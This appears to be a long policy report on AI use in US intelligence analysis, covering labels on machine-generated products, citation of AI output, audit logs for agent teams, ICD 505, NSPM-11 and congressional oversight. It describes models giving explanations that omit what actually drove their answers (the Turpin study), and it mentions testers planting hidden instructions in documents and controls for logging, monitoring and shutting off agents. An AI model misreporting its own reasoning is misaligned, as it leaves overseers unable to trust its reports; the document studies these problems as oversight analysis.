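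Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that they had kept most of their manual flying skills despite years of automated flying. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Those who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew kept more of these mental skills.

The colonoscopy result probably applies best to imagery analysts, who also search pictures for small objects. All-source analysts do slower work with much less feedback, so a decline in their skills might take longer to appear and be harder to detect. The pilots' results suggest that these analysts could go on writing well while getting worse at keeping several explanations in mind. None of these studies measured intelligence analysts, and some lost skills may not matter. An agency needs to preserve the skills that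 analysts use to check machines, to work when the systems fail, and to handle questions with too little data for a model. Ellison considers handling such questions a lasting part of the job.

The CIA has said little publicly about what its AI training covers and has published no test of whether trained officers catch more errors. According to Ellison, most analysts get little training in what AI outputs represent. He argues that they need to understand what a given output can and cannot support, but not how to build the tools. A short introductory course might backfire if it left officers with moderate knowledge, which was associated with the most switching in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. West Point's programme is longer and builds from basic concepts to applied work.

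To test whether early practice without AI helps analysts catch errors, the CIA could have half of its new analysts do most of their first year's drafting without it, while the other half use assistants from the start. After two more years, it could give both groups the same drafts with planted errors and compare how many they catch. The CIA would have the results around the end of 2029, by which time Ellis expects every analytic platform to already have assistants.

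## Labels, citations and records of what the machine did

Reviewers are more likely to check a machine's work if they know that a machine did it. The US officials who nearly had a Chinese ship boarded because of a chatbot's mistake apparently did not know that AI was involved. An analyst had used AI again to put the chatbot's answer into the standard format of an intelligence report, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relayed CNN's reporting. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in that format.

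A label on the report might have led someone to ask questions sooner, and a citation could have shown that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot had misread the ship's manifest or the analyst had left something out, officials would have needed a record of what he gave it and what it replied.

### The label on the product

In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said the agency had begun putting a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around its AI-generated products. He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask more questions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He suggested the NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to do this routinely.

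The template includes a matrix that shows whether software interpreted the image, sent out the product, or did both. For example, software might count the fuel trucks at the missile brigade's garrison and an analyst might release the count, or an analyst might count the trucks and software might send her report to everyone who follows the brigade. A commander has more reason to question the count when software made it. Whitworth also called the labelled products "100 percent machine-generated", which fits only those where software did both jobs. The NGA did not release the template, so the public cannot see how it describes mixed cases.

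Software fills in the label from information attached to each product, so analysts can't forget to add it, but the label will be wrong if that information is wrong. Nothing in Whitworth's description suggests that the label gives an error rate. Without one, a commander would learn that software had counted 12 trucks, but not how often such counts are wrong.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies more broadly, requiring all 18 agencies to inform recipients, "such as through a watermark", when the community's AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. That can be sensible, since a label might reveal that the agency can automatically translate a dialect its speakers thought was safe. But the directive does not require agencies to disclose using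 an exception, so readers can't assume that people did all the work on an unlabelled product.

The rule also leaves out most uses of free public AI tools, if the agency has not modified them and uses them on the same terms as everyone else. It is unclear whether the report on the Chinese ship needed a notice. Its author worked at Special Operations Command, which is not itself one of the 18 agencies, and CNN could not find out whether he used a commercial or a government chatbot. Experts told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

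### When every draft passes through AI

ODNI does not define "substantially influenced". Once the CIA has built assistants into all its analytic platforms, which it plans to do by about 2028, AI will play some part in nearly every draft.

A label that appears on nearly everything is almost useless to a reader. Suppose 4 per cent of labelled products and 2 per cent of unlabelled ones contain a serious error. If the agency labels one product in ten, the average error rate is 2.2 per cent, so seeing the label should nearly double a reader's estimate of the risk. If it labels 95 per cent of products, the average is 3.9 per cent, and the label should raise the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points.

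Counting AI-written words would be a poor way to set the threshold. An analyst might decide that the brigade will probably move, then have a model write the whole paper explaining why. The model would have more influence on an assessment that another analyst wrote entirely herself after it persuaded her to change "roughly even chance" to "likely".

A better test is whether the likelihood, the confidence level or the main evidence would probably have been different without AI. Correcting the spelling would not count, but translating the railway clerk's call would, unless a linguist had checked the translation. Sorting would often count too, because the ranking program may have hidden a report that supported a different conclusion. Most assessments would still need a notice under this test, so the notice has to describe what the AI did.

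The NGA's matrix does this for two tasks. The US Geological Survey (USGS) has sample statements for scientists that go further, with separate wording for tasks such as writing code and summarising literature. The statements also describe how people checked the results. A notice on the brigade assessment might read: "AI translated the intercept and drafted the text. An analyst set the likelihood and checked all five citations."

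A proposal published by Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, would require a prominent disclosure, a certificate of accuracy and a citation for every AI-generated passage. That would work for a letter with one generated paragraph, but if a model drafted an entire assessment, every sentence would carry the same note and readers would soon stop looking at it.

### Whether labels move trust in the right direction

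A useful label would make readers doubt false claims more than true ones. In an experiment described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers thought people took the label to mean that AI had written the whole text unsupervised. In another study, readers trusted labelled news articles less even though they rated them as accurate and fair.

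Disclosing AI use also reduces trust outside news. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosure reduced trust even among those who had already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which attributes the research to Schilke and Reimann, adds that trust fell less among people who thought well of AI. Two policymakers who read the same label on the brigade assessment could therefore discount the assessment by different amounts, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

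*LLM or Human?* also cites research in which disclosure did not change readers' trust in the quality of a text but made its author seem less qualified and less hard-working. If managers react the same way, analysts have a reason to understate how much AI they used. This is an argument for generating the notice automatically, as the NGA does. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) warns that when AI use is hidden, readers may credit the text to a person and think worse of it if they later learn that AI was involved.

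The effect may weaken as people get used to AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which labels made a representative sample of British adults rate texts as less accurate. The effect was smaller when the researchers first drew attention to the use of AI in writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that the penalty appears where readers believe some texts come from AI and others don't. If all of an agency's products involve AI, readers may come to ignore the label.

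These experiments mostly tested the public on news, online texts and similar material, whereas a president's advisers can question the briefer and have more at stake. Even so, a drop in trust does not show that a label works. Suppose machine counts of fuel trucks are right 95 per cent of the time and analysts' counts 90 per cent. A label that made a commander trust the machine's count less than the analyst's would leave him worse informed than no label. If the agency has measured the error rate for that kind of count, giving it would help.

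An agency could test its label on the staff who read its products. It could give them assessments containing planted errors, with and without the label, and record which claims they questioned. If the label made them question sound and faulty claims equally often, it would mostly waste their time.

### Citing a machine

ODNI issued its standard on citing open-source material, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network. The standard covers publicly and commercially available information, and MeriTalk reported that it applies to all-source products as well as purely open-source ones.

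The 2017 version of the standard did not mention AI. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source analysts, the new version treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader needs to judge. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post on the standard, lists what the analyst must record: the tool's name and version, its settings, where its training data came from, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

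Mason, in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, gives a sample descriptor for generative AI. It names the platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the city of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. The descriptor does not identify the model version or show whether anyone checked that the cited articles exist and support the text.

Citing a model's output does not make it evidence. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* tells students to check what AI produces against credible sources and cite those instead. The same reasoning applies to the brigade. If a model writes that a clerk confirmed a wagon booking, the evidence is the intercept. If an analyst cites both the intercept and the model's summary of it, a hurried reader may mistake one source for two.

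Some machine outputs are useful evidence even before a person has checked them. Suppose a detector reports fuel trucks in 90 per cent of the images that contain them and in 5 per cent of the images that don't. A detection is then 18 times as likely when trucks are present as when they are absent. A language model's statement that the trucks have left usually has no measured error rate, so an analyst can't tell how much it should change her estimate.

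Condensing a report can also change how reliable its source looks. ICD 206, ODNI's directive on sourcing, requires analysts who substantially change a source descriptor to say so and explain why. A model might shorten "accurate on brigade matters, but wants money" to "accurate" without the analyst noticing, and she would still have to disclose and explain the change.

Pangea Research explains that if a data supplier did not create the material it sells, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes. This would help an analyst see that three websites had copied one rumour about the brigade. The one-year minimum for preserving sources that may vanish applies here too, though Zubic reports longer periods for products such as National Intelligence Estimates. A year is enough to check a two-week forecast, but an office that scores a five-year forecast will need the sources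 for longer.

ICS 206-01 covers open sources, but agencies have published no equally detailed rule for citing a model that summarised secret intercepts. CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, Ellis said, according to The Cipher Brief.

### A record of one key judgment

An endnote can hold a model's name and prompt, but not everything a team of agents did in an afternoon, so the agency needs an internal record of that work. ODNI's directive on AI requires agencies to keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Agencies must also audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a shared registry. The directive does not prescribe a record for each judgment, so the example record below is invented.

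| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Key judgment | The missile brigade will probably move to the border within two weeks (low confidence) |
| Instructions | The officer's question, her order to test at least one other explanation, and the standing instructions given to each agent |
| Models | Name, version and settings for each agent |
| Sources retrieved | Text and identifiers of 31 reports, five of them cited in the product |
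| Tool calls | 14 searches with times and results; one request for a satellite pass, which the officer approved; cloud hid the garrison |
| Explanations rejected | Spring exercise: the brigade drove to its last three. Repairs: a search for depot bookings found none |
| Likelihood | Analyst, before reading the draft: 50%. Model: 90%, then 75% after it counted the informant's two reports as one. Final: 65% |
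| Human edits | "Missiles are on rail wagons" became "a railway clerk has confirmed a booking of wagons nearby" |
| Checks and release | Who opened which citations, who approved the text, and when |

If the brigade later turns out to have been on exercise, the office can trace what happened to an intercept that mentioned the exercise. If the intercept is missing from the 31 reports, the search failed to find it or an earlier filter had removed it. If it is among the 31 but not in the draft, the agents found it but did not use it. These faults need different fixes, but the finished paragraph would look the same in both cases.

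The search for depot bookings should be recorded even though it found nothing. *Symposium* (2026), a design for keeping auditable records of AI agents that do scientific research, requires every published output to cite the analysis that produced it. It also allows an analysis that led to no output to be recorded, if it established something a later researcher would otherwise have to rediscover. A colleague who wonders about repairs next week can see from the record which databases the team searched and when.

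Reviewers also need to know what the model did not receive. Daniel Suitor, who works on intelligence for the software company Legion, pointed out in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system knows what she left out, but her reviewer does not. If she left out the paragraph describing the informant's motives, the model's summary may present him as a neutral witness. Suitor wants the record to show what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells such systems, but his point applies no matter who makes them.

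### A model's account of its own reasoning

The sample record omits the model's explanation of why it chose 75 per cent. An agency might well keep the explanation, but should not assume it gives the cause of the estimate. A model writes an explanation in the same way as any other text. Even when it writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning may leave out something in the input that influenced the answer.

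Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Those were early models, but the experiment shows why a plausible explanation is not enough to establish why a model gave its answer. In the brigade's case, the officer's question might imply that she expects a redeployment. The model might raise its estimate to match, then cite the fuel trucks as its reason.

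A log of an agent's actions does not explain why the agent took them. *AI Identity* (2026) says that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its developers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

The office can learn more by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the model's explanation lists the officers' cancelled leave as the main reason for its estimate. If the office removes that report and the average estimate over ten runs falls only from 75 to 74 per cent, the report evidently made little difference. The office would also have to remove the ally's copy of the informant's claim, because the model could still rely on it.

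The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners building an intelligence team around AI, also warns against relying on a model's account of its reasoning. They would record the analyst's judgements instead. People misjudge their own reasons too, so an analyst's note is more trustworthy if she writes it before she sees the machine's answer.

### Running the same question again

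An auditor may want to repeat the run that led to the brigade judgment, but a model can give different replies to identical requests. A run by a team of agents is harder to repeat because each step depends on the ones before it. If each of 20 steps has a 98 per cent chance of coming out the same, the whole run will repeat only about two times in three.

By the time of the audit, the supplier may also have replaced the model, an agency may have withdrawn one of the 31 reports, and a web page may have disappeared. ODNI's directive requires agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of planned changes to their AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, but notice doesn't preserve the old model. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep a copy, while one that rents access would need the supplier to agree to keep the old version available.

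A record is useful even if nobody can repeat the run. An auditor can still read the passages the model received and the text it produced, as long as the office stored the passages themselves and not only the report numbers. The office should also prevent analysts and agents from altering past entries. A cryptographic signature can reveal later tampering, but it doesn't show whether the recorded judgement was good.

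### Sending the record with the product

*After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the record of an analysis should become the main thing an agency delivers. A finished assessment usually leaves out the explanations analysts considered and their doubts about sources. The essay proposes giving readers a searchable log that shows each item's source, the system action that surfaced it and the analyst's decisions about it. The log would preserve each judgement as the analyst made it, so the agency could score it later. The essay concedes that recording judgements does not by itself make analysts more accurate, and that its approach has yet to be proven over a long period.

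There is a strong case for letting reviewers and other agencies that coordinate on the text see the log. NSA analysts who think the brigade assessment relies too heavily on the clerk's call could see in minutes which other intercepts the search had returned, though they would still need time to read the log.

Sending the whole record to policymakers is harder to justify. It might reveal who the informant is, and many readers of the assessment would not have clearance for all 31 reports. Under ODNI's directive, if a model could reveal secret data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification of that data unless officers have grounds to mark it differently. The record could therefore have a higher classification than the assessment.

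A reader could also quote the record selectively. An official who wanted to reinforce the border might cite the model's first estimate of 90 per cent, although the model had reached it by counting one informant twice. Analysts who expected this might write their notes to defend themselves, which would make the record less useful for finding mistakes.

The essay suggests that customers could put questions to a chat system connected to the analysts' latest judgements, which would write new text for each question. If an official asked whether the brigade would still move after the ally reinforced its border, the answer might be an assessment that no analyst had written and no other agency had seen. It would need its own label and record, and for a question that important, an analyst should check the answer before the official sees it.

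Policymakers could instead receive only the parts of the record that might change their decision. For the brigade, they would learn that the spring exercise was the main alternative, that cloud prevented a new look at the missile shelters, and that AI translated the intercept. Cleared staff could ask to see the rest.

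## Rules and outside oversight

A record of how a team of agents assessed the missile brigade is useful only if someone has the authority to read it and act on it. In the United States, the agency that uses an AI system also approves, tests and audits it, and decides when to stop using it. Inspectors general and congressional committees can investigate, but analysts can start using a system without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

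### Approval, testing and audits under ICD 505

Avril Haines signed ICD 505, ODNI's directive on AI, on 17 January 2025, in her last days as Director of National Intelligence (DNI). It requires each of the 18 agencies to appoint a chief AI officer. ODNI must also appoint one for the whole community, who chairs a council of the agencies' officers.

An agency that wants its analysts to use the seven agents on the brigade team must have a process for deciding that the system suits the task, assess the system's likely impact, and enter every model the agents run on in a registry that other agencies can search. Once analysts are using the team, the agency must audit it periodically and test for unexpected changes in performance, either continuously or at intervals it chooses. Testers who want to attack the agents, for example by hiding instructions in a document, need advance approval from the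 agency's chief AI officer. Analysts must know how to report concerns, and the agency must have a way to receive anonymous complaints when appropriate.

The chief AI officer oversees a system until the agency stops using it, so that officer is the obvious person to switch it off. But ICD 505 sets no error rate at which an agency must do so. The agency audits itself, and only its own staff need to be able to verify the results. ODNI's civil liberties officer reports on AI oversight at least once a year to the DNI rather than Congress.

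An agency may also waive the minimum risk practices. It must tell the community's chief AI officer within three days of issuing or renewing a waiver, but doesn't need that officer's consent. Analysts could therefore use the brigade team for up to three days before anyone outside the agency learned that it had skipped a required test.

Some departments have looser rules. A Department of Homeland Security policy that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. The department's intelligence office is one of the 18 intelligence agencies, so ICD 505 still applies to its intelligence work and requires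 the office to report waivers to ODNI.

ICD 505 also commits agencies to the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, which ODNI published in 2020. Under these principles, AI should be lawful, transparent and accountable, objective and equitable, centred on people, secure, and informed by science. A companion framework turns the principles into questions for officers to ask at each stage of a project. These questions help an office notice a problem, but they don't determine whether a 5 per cent error rate is acceptable for judging a brigade's movements.

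### What the June 2026 memorandum orders

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay", and buy from several suppliers. Agencies must also test and validate what they adopt. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it.

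In his memorandum, Trump forbids the agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Agency heads and commanders remain accountable for compliance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little by itself, because such surveillance is already illegal, and the harder question is who decides what the law allows. No one can enforce the memorandum in court, because it creates no legal rights against the government.

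Agencies must also ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help analysts, because a supplier could not replace the model between drafts of a report without telling the agency. But the supplier would also need approval before fixing a dangerous fault. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, a contract can forbid the supplier to switch it off, but the supplier will still be able to do so.

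The memorandum set two deadlines, 90 and 120 days after its signature. The table lists the tasks that matter most to intelligence analysis.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Will the public see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Not stated |
| 3 September | Annex on sensitive issues | No, it is classified |
| 3 September | Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | Not stated |
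| 3 October | Faster purchasing of advanced models | Not stated |
| 3 October | Training curriculum on AI | Not stated |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for managing AI risk | Planned, after White House review |
| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Where appropriate, after White House review |

By early December there was no public confirmation that officials had met any of these deadlines. They may have met some in secret, since the memorandum lets them classify much of the work. But the governance policy is meant to replace rules that were public, and until it is published, outsiders cannot tell what an agency must do before it uses a team of AI agents.

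### The gap left by the old rules

NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". The most important of that guidance was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that posed particular risks, and set minimum practices for managing those risks. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that agencies had to train users to watch for errors instead of trusting AI blindly, and to review any waiver at least once a year.

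The framework prohibited agencies from sending out intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that would let readers recognise it as such. ICD 505 still has a similar rule on notifying recipients, though with exceptions.

ODNI has amended ICD 505 since Haines signed it, but only to reflect Trump's executive orders of January 2025, mainly on diversity programmes. The published text still relies on NSM-25. It also refers to chief AI officers appointed under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked that January. ODNI has not published an amendment responding to NSPM-11.

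ICD 505 probably remains in force. It has its own basis in statute, and NSPM-11 directs agency heads to update their existing policies once the new guidance arrives, which implies those policies continue until then. The rules on chief AI officers, audits, the registry and ongoing testing don't depend on NSM-25.

The rules on risk depend on NSM-25 and its framework. Agencies must perform impact assessments consistent with both, and the intelligence community's own risk rules must include the framework's minimum practices. If ODNI copied those practices into separate guidance before June 2026, agencies may still have to follow them. If it didn't, an agency could argue that it has no minimum practices to waive, and therefore no waivers to report within three days.

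Under NSPM-11, the replacement policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. The Office of Management and Budget set those rules in memorandum M-25-21, which directs agencies to promote AI while keeping "strong safeguards" for civil rights and privacy. Agencies must have a chief AI officer and follow risk practices for high-impact uses, according to AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A close match would therefore restore part of what Trump rescinded.

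### The case for the change and the objections to it

The administration argues that the old rules left intelligence officers and troops with worse tools than they could have had. NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Delay can do harm that no audit will record. For example, an analyst without a good search tool may miss the report that explains a brigade's movements. But the CIA tested its roughly 300 AI projects while NSM-25 was in force, so the old rules allowed many experiments, though they may have slowed the move to regular use.

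Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Two former officials, writing separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, saw less of a break. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together, and that the government is developing its own ways to test models it cannot build. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also co-wrote the aircraft-identification study, found more continuity than change. He mainly doubted whether this White House would respect the checks that make accountability work.

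The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, made two more specific objections in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The stronger one is that the old framework listed concrete steps for protecting rights, while the new memorandum directs agencies to respect rights without explaining how. That objection will hold until the promised governance policy appears with comparable steps.

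EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. A presidential memorandum can't remove those protections, and NSPM-11 requires agencies to follow applicable law. But an officer who relied on the memorandum's wording when setting up a search agent might protect citizens' data and overlook that of permanent residents, whom surveillance law also protects.

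### Limits written by a supplier

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over who may limit the use of a model after the government has bought it. Nguyen recounts that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. By late October 2026, Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

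NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can make an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interpreted the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

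The government can argue that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide what intelligence agencies may do, and that an agency can't rely on a tool its supplier might withdraw in a crisis. A company can answer that its model enables kinds of surveillance that legislators never considered, and that officials often decide in secret what counts as lawful. Nguyen concluded that Congress should set the limits. A statute would also last longer than a contract term, which an agency can avoid by changing suppliers.

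### Congress and the inspectors general

Congress has set some requirements that a president cannot rescind by memorandum. Under section 6702 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023, as later amended, the DNI must set policies on monitoring models, retraining or retiring them, and preparing them for audit. The policies must follow the ethics principles or their successors, and the DNI must review them every year. The community's chief AI officer, or another officer the DNI picks, must set testing standards proportionate to risk, according to the copy of the statute on congress.wiki.

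The latest intelligence authorization act, for fiscal year 2026, became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The Senate intelligence committee approved a bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3, according to JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*, and the House committee approved a separate one in July. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. Congress usually attaches the intelligence act to the defence act, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the committees will have new leaders.

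The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would give the committees more warning by requiring the DNI to send them a classified report every six months. The report would cover new or high-impact uses of AI that agencies were considering for the following year, including any tests done and any still needed. The committees could then ask about the brigade team before analysts began to rely on it. They could not veto it directly, but they could try to restrict its funding.

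The House bill would create a chief AI officer for the community in statute, so a future DNI could not abolish the post. It would also give the community's inspector general more law enforcement powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Those powers are meant for investigating fraud, waste and mismanagement. The power to make arrests would not help the inspector general find out why a search agent missed the exercise report, because that takes people who can test software.

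Inspectors general can examine an agency's AI without waiting for a complaint, as they did with Maven. But the CIA's director can block an inquiry by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees. By law, agencies must keep those committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The committees therefore depend heavily on what agencies tell them, which they often can't discuss in public.

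Congress can also question the companies that supply the models, but this may become harder. On 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to Crowell & Moring. If a committee asked a supplier how often its model misread intercepts, the supplier would have to tell the White House, which might claim that some of the answer was privileged.

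Other checks within the executive branch have weakened. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum. In October 2026 he also put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of the White House's AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Outside review is now more important because Clayton must set safeguards for the intelligence agencies' AI while leading an AI policy that emphasises speed.

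### Overseers in allied countries

Britain, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands have permanent bodies that are outside the agencies and mainly oversee intelligence work. Some can refuse permission in advance, which no American inspector general can do.

| Country | Approval in advance | Review afterwards | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Judicial commissioners must approve warrants for the most intrusive powers | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects agencies | A tribunal can cancel warrants and order the destruction of records |
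| Canada | The Intelligence Commissioner must approve some ministerial authorisations | The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews any agency's security work | NSIRA can only recommend |
| Australia | Ministers approve most warrants | The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can compel evidence and enter premises | The Inspector-General can only recommend |
| Netherlands | An independent board must approve the use of special powers | A review committee, the CTIVD, investigates the two intelligence services | The CTIVD can stop some cyber operations and, in complaint cases, order the deletion of data |

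The most relevant published review is by the Dutch committee, the CTIVD, which in 2022 examined tools that automatically search open sources, including large collections of personal data from commercial suppliers. It found that the law did not provide adequate safeguards for such intrusive searches. That year it also upheld a complaint and ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets. Canada's NSIRA has opened a review of how security agencies use and govern AI. The British and Australian overseers do not seem to have published anything as detailed on AI.

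Most of these powers concern the collection and use of data about people far more than the quality of analysis. A British commissioner could refuse a warrant to intercept calls near the brigade's garrison, but would not decide whether AI agents may draft a key judgment from those calls. Dutch law comes closer by forbidding the services to take measures against a person based solely on the results of automated data analysis, but that ban would not cover a judgment about a foreign brigade.

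### Rules for outputs and rules for actions

Most of the American rules are written for cases where a machine produces an output and a person then decides what to do with it. ICD 505 gives staff the right to challenge and reject AI-derived "recommendations and findings". The 2024 framework and M-25-21 both define high-impact AI largely by whether its output is a principal basis for an important decision. The statute's examples of what to test are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, and an agency can score each of these one output at a time.

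These rules work well for a single translated call. With the brigade team, the most damaging step may be one that nobody thinks of as an output, such as the coordinating agent's decision to cancel the remaining searches on the spring exercise. If the analyst never sees that decision, she can't reject it. The registry doesn't solve this either, because it lists models but not the tools and permissions they are given. Two offices could run the same registered model with different tools and permissions, and one team might be much more dangerous than the other.

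Some existing rules extend to a chain of actions. ICD 505 requires an agency to be able to audit its AI along with the associated software and data, which should include the agents' tools and their messages to each other. NSPM-11's definition of controllability covers a system's operation as well as its outcomes. An agency could read either rule as requiring a log of every step and a way to stop the team partway through a task. Neither rule specifies which steps a person must approve beforehand.

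The Senate bill is the first of these texts to deal with agents directly. It defines an agentic system as one that chooses its own actions and can carry them out on information systems or data. The definition excludes systems that only give a person information or advice. The brigade team would probably qualify, because it searches databases itself, but a drafting assistant that only summarised reports an analyst gave it would not.

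The bill would give the DNI a year to review whether the community's identity and access controls work for agents, including whether officials can trace each action to a cleared person. Until then, outside departments could not use the community's information in their own agents. The DNI would then have to issue guidance on agents and consider requiring agencies to log agents' actions and be able to reverse harmful ones, but the guidance could omit these requirements. Agencies also can't reverse some actions, such as asking an ally a question.

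In November, House Republicans introduced a bill with firmer controls. The bill would let agencies see every agent on their networks, restrict its access, monitor it and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill covers only federal civilian systems, so it would not apply to the classified networks where the brigade team would work.

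Agents also change the work of inspectors. In Britain, analysts who search bulk data must record why each search is necessary and proportionate, and inspectors read a sample of these reasons. Suppose agents run 1,400 searches in a week and 14 of them are improper. An inspector who reads 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one improper search, and would have to read about 270 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. An agent could also write a plausible reason for every search, including the improper ones. But a complete log would let the inspector use software to compare all 1,400 searches with the questions that officers had approved, which is rarely possible when people keep the records by hand.

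The Senate bill would also require a process for tracking AI incidents across the intelligence community, but only those that compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That would include a break-in but probably not an error such as counting one informant as two sources, even if the error reached the president.

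## Who answers when an AI-assisted product is wrong

Under ICD 505, ODNI's directive on AI, intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable" for the analysis, decisions and outcomes they derive from AI. They therefore can't blame the machine if an error by a team of agents reaches the president. But the clause doesn't identify which person must answer, and dozens of people may have contributed to one assessment.

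In its summary of the June 2026 memorandum, the White House promised "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". That chain runs up through agency heads to the president. After a failure, an analyst could cite it to argue that her director should answer for the error, while the director could cite ICD 505 to argue that the analyst should.

### What "accountable" can mean

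Being accountable for a wrong assessment can mean explaining how the error happened, correcting the assessment and warning everyone who read it, accepting a penalty, or compensating and protecting the people it harmed. One person can rarely do all of this. An engineer may be the only one who can explain why a search agent missed a report, but she can't withdraw an assessment already sent to the White House. If the agency dismisses the analyst, someone still has to tell the president that the judgement has changed.

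ICD 505 deals mostly with explanation and correction. It requires each agency to have a process for identifying who is accountable for inaccurate AI outputs and for responding to those outputs. Staff are also accountable for keeping to each system's approved uses, which covers misuse, but an analyst can follow every rule and still send out a wrong judgement. The directive sets no penalties and offers nothing to people outside the agency who are harmed by a wrong assessment.

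### How investigators traced the Iraq estimate

Agencies struggled to assign responsibility long before they had language models. In October 2002, the US intelligence community judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee published its inquiry in July 2004, and a presidential commission reported in March 2005, almost two and a half years after the estimate.

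Investigators traced the claim about mobile biological weapons facilities to Curveball, who had talked to German intelligence. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The DIA distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to check whether he was reliable. Some CIA officers doubted him, but the commission heard conflicting accounts of whether anyone had told the agency's director, George Tenet. A log of an agent team's work would settle some disputes of this kind, but not disputes about what two people said to each other.

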